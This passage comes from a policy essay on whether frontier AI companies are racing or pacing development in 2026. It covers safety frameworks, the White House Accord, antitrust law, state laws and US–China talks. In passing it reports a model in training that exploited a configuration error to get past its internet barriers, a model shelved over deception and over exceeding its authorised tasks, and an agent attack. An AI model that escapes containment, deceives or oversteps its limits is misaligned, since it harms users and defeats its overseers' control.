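Developers' refusal to pause in 2023 fits the race argument, but they may also have seen little benefit in pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei says that a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other developers thought the same, they would have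 carried on even without rivals, so their refusal to pause is weak evidence that competition drove them.

Musk's conduct is more informative, because he signed the letter and then announced his own AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), that July. Wanting everyone to stop but competing when they don't isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would do both.

### Promises that depend on rivals

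OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it has never announced that it was invoking the clause.

Later promises cover the opposite case, in which a rival is less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs its response to dangerous capabilities, and said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic similarly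 said in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its policy a unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the clearest case so far of a company weakening a promise because of competition, as the race argument predicts.

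The clauses about rivals are harder to interpret. A company that says "we will be careful for as long as you are" makes the kind of conditional threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. But the threat works only if each company can tell how careful the others are. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in that position might relax its safeguards because of a false rumour about a rival.

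Not every revision has weakened the promises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in September that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and didn't sufficiently cover how companies develop them. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to make a leading model significantly more capable.

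Some employees have left because they did not think such measures were enough. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI firms put competition ahead of safety. Coxon's experience at both companies makes the complaint worth taking seriously. But resignations are a biased sample of employee opinion, because employees who are satisfied with their company's caution rarely announce it.

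### From endorsements to delays

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that the industry should slow down, because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He also thought that researchers could make use of the extra time, because they could now learn a great deal from current models.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can take only the first step alone, and Amodei argues that coordinated pacing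 would buy time without companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead. He therefore accepts much of the race argument even in his plan for restraint.

Rivals responded warmly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

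Withholding an AI model from release protects the public from misuse, but it could make the race harder to control. The company can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals will be slower to find out how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, that kind of delay in learning about a rival's progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic also acted:

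| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days in September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |

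The first of these is the weakest evidence of restraint. OpenAI says the halt came "at a real competitive cost", but it followed an accident that would lead a company to stop however fierce the competition. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get around the barriers between it and the internet.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to give up the planned release. However, customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company interested only in sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*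 (2026) says more generally that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

Amodei says Anthropic's training delay did not follow any incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Those employees cannot spend the same hours making models more capable, so Anthropic gives up some capabilities work even if the model arrives on schedule.

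The strict version of the prediction, that no leading company will slow down unless its rivals do, is therefore hard to defend. A weaker version still fits, since all the completed delays were short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less than the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

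The weaker version of the race argument could become as hard to refute as the claim that every ban only delays a technology. Its defenders should say in advance how long a delay would have to last to count against it. For example, they could predict that until the end of 2028 no frontier developer will hold back training for more than six months while a rival of similar ability continues.

### What the White House Accord requires

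On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main provisions:

| What the companies promised | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|
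| To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | What level of danger would require a company to stop |
| To have an internal team check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | How quickly somebody must fix them |
| To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and by what standard the auditor judges |
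| To have an independent committee of the board oversee all this | What happens if the committee fails to act |
| To meet and set standards and best practices | When they must agree, and whether a company must follow the result |

None of these provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI. The promise about hacking comes closest because, read literally, it would require a company to hold back any model that kept breaking into other people's computers. But the company would judge when the problem was solved, and the auditor would assess whether the company's controls worked "as intended", a standard the company could meet by setting low goals for them.

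The signatories also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, the Accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism (NDTV Profit (2026), *Robust Internal Control*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This will be difficult, because the Accord sends auditors' reports to the audited company's own board and does not require anyone to show them to rivals.

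The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House that day but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the companies' instructions as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

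So far the Accord fits the prediction that competitors will sign only nonbinding agreements. It could still become useful if the regular meetings produce a common standard and the auditors can publish what they find. Experience with outside evaluators suggests that full access will be hard to get. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies keep those secrets from one another, so competition weakens even the promise of access, which was supposed to make their restraint visible.

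### Antitrust law and state law

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, because customers then usually pay more or get worse products.

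American law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to delay their models, but it allows each company to decide for itself after watching the others. OpenAI could lawfully delay a model because its own tests went badly. It would take a much greater legal risk if it promised to delay on condition that Anthropic did too. Companies can therefore match one another's restraint, but the law discourages the explicit agreements that would make matching more reliable.

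The executives disagree about how much this matters. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow companies to discuss safety, whereas Altman said companies did not need an exemption to begin. By early November, lawyers were advising companies on the subject in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions from the US Chamber of Commerce that month opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit has not resolved whether any agreement existed.

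A government can remove the difficulty by imposing the same rule on everyone. Some American states have started doing this, though their laws deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in $1 million in under ten minutes. An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

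None of these laws limits how fast companies can develop AI, but they give companies something to lose by breaking a published promise. That could also encourage companies to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and fears that companies will prepare one set of commitments for the law and another for themselves.

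### Talks between the United States and China

National governments could regulate companies that the states cannot, but the American government has mostly treated the race as a reason not to. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States must keep its lead over China (Business Standard). In November he told foreign leaders that the country opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

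The two governments have nevertheless been talking. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but still wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, reported by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

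The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, so nobody can check compliance against published terms.

An incident channel is a modest exception. It could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway software for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow either country down. Even countries competing intensely could agree to one, because both benefit from avoiding an accidental war. A better test of restraint would be an agreement that required each country to give up something it wanted, such as a training run that might put it ahead.

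### Whether development slowed

By the usual measures, AI progressed quickly after the September statements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch's index by five points. The recent trend is 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, so even a complete six-week halt in progress would be hard to see in such data.

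These releases are weak evidence that the September promises were empty. Companies plan and train models months before they sell them, so most of the work on the November models probably came before Amodei's essay. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Models that enter training in 2027 will be a fairer test, because companies will have had time to change their plans.

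Anthropic has also adopted a small speed limit. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research on future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose that each generation of AI takes *D* days to build with help from the previous one, and that all work stops during a wait of *W* days. Development then runs at this fraction of its former speed:

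$$\frac{D}{D+W}$$

If a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait reduces development to 87% of the speed it would have without the wait, and a 75-day wait reduces it to 55%. If AI shortens a generation to 14 days, the same waits reduce it to 50% and 16%. A short wait therefore slows a company only a little now but would slow it much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. A 14-day wait also limits any company to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to four. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers can keep working with an older model while they wait.

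Outsiders need a better way to see whether a company has slowed down. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. If a company slowed down, its models' perplexity should fall more slowly. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that nobody else can verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own code. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

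### Race, restraint or protection from competitors

The race may be continuing, since the companies loosened earlier promises, signed an agreement that does not limit their speed and kept releasing stronger models. Google's recent releases are the most important evidence, but it is too early to tell whether Google will keep racing or is only catching up with Anthropic, which would be consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

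A more hopeful reading is that companies have begun to show restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted delays, and Anthropic has moved staff, without any law requiring it. On this reading, the delays are short because companies cannot risk longer ones until a rule covers everybody. Investors have not obviously punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the training delay, though a one-day rise in a newly listed share could have many causes.

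Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a start-up that makes AI videos, argues that the largest companies can afford "armies of lawyers" and would end up writing the rules that keep others out. A headline in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Such critics can point to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. Politico published the draft in October. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

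It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies support regulation to handicap their rivals, but that motive explains some of the evidence poorly. A company that only wanted to handicap its rivals would have little reason to delay its own model before any rule applied to them. New York's law exempts small developers, and Amodei's proposals would fall most heavily on companies like Anthropic. Those proposals would still make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier, the part of the market that the leading companies most want to keep.

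Self-interested restraint also reduces risk while it lasts, but the motive matters to forecasters because it affects when the restraint will end. A company that mainly fears losing control of its AI is likely to stay careful even if it falls behind, whereas one that wants protection from competitors will lose interest in rules that don't provide it.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Several events in the next two years should look different depending on which reading is right:

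| Event | If the race persists | If restraint has begun | If incumbents want protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model planned for training misses the company's own safety standard | The company lowers the standard | It delays again | It delays, but asks for rules that would also hold back newcomers |
| A cautious company falls six months behind | It shortens its safety tests | It keeps them and publishes the results | It asks the government to restrict whoever is ahead |
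| An outside evaluator finds a serious fault | The company releases the model anyway or limits the evaluator's access | It fixes the fault and lets the evaluator publish | It publicises similar faults in smaller rivals' models |
| Congress considers a binding limit on the largest training runs | Companies oppose it | They support it even where it hurts them most | They support it only if it spares their existing models |

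The first of these could happen within weeks. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. A second delay would be better evidence of restraint than the first, because rivals will have had longer to catch up and Anthropic now has public shareholders. It listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Starting training on time would be informative only if an outside evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had met the standard it set beforehand.

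Congress is a harder test because a binding law would turn general support for pacing into specific obligations. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill backed by all of them would need four other senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 other senators and up to 40 other representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get past a filibuster, but that a veto would be very hard to override unless public concern grows.

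Companies risk little by supporting a strict bill while they expect Trump to veto it. Their lobbying will reveal more if Congress attaches a limit on the speed of AI development to a spending bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already want to go further. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but it has not said who should decide whether building it would mean surrendering that control.
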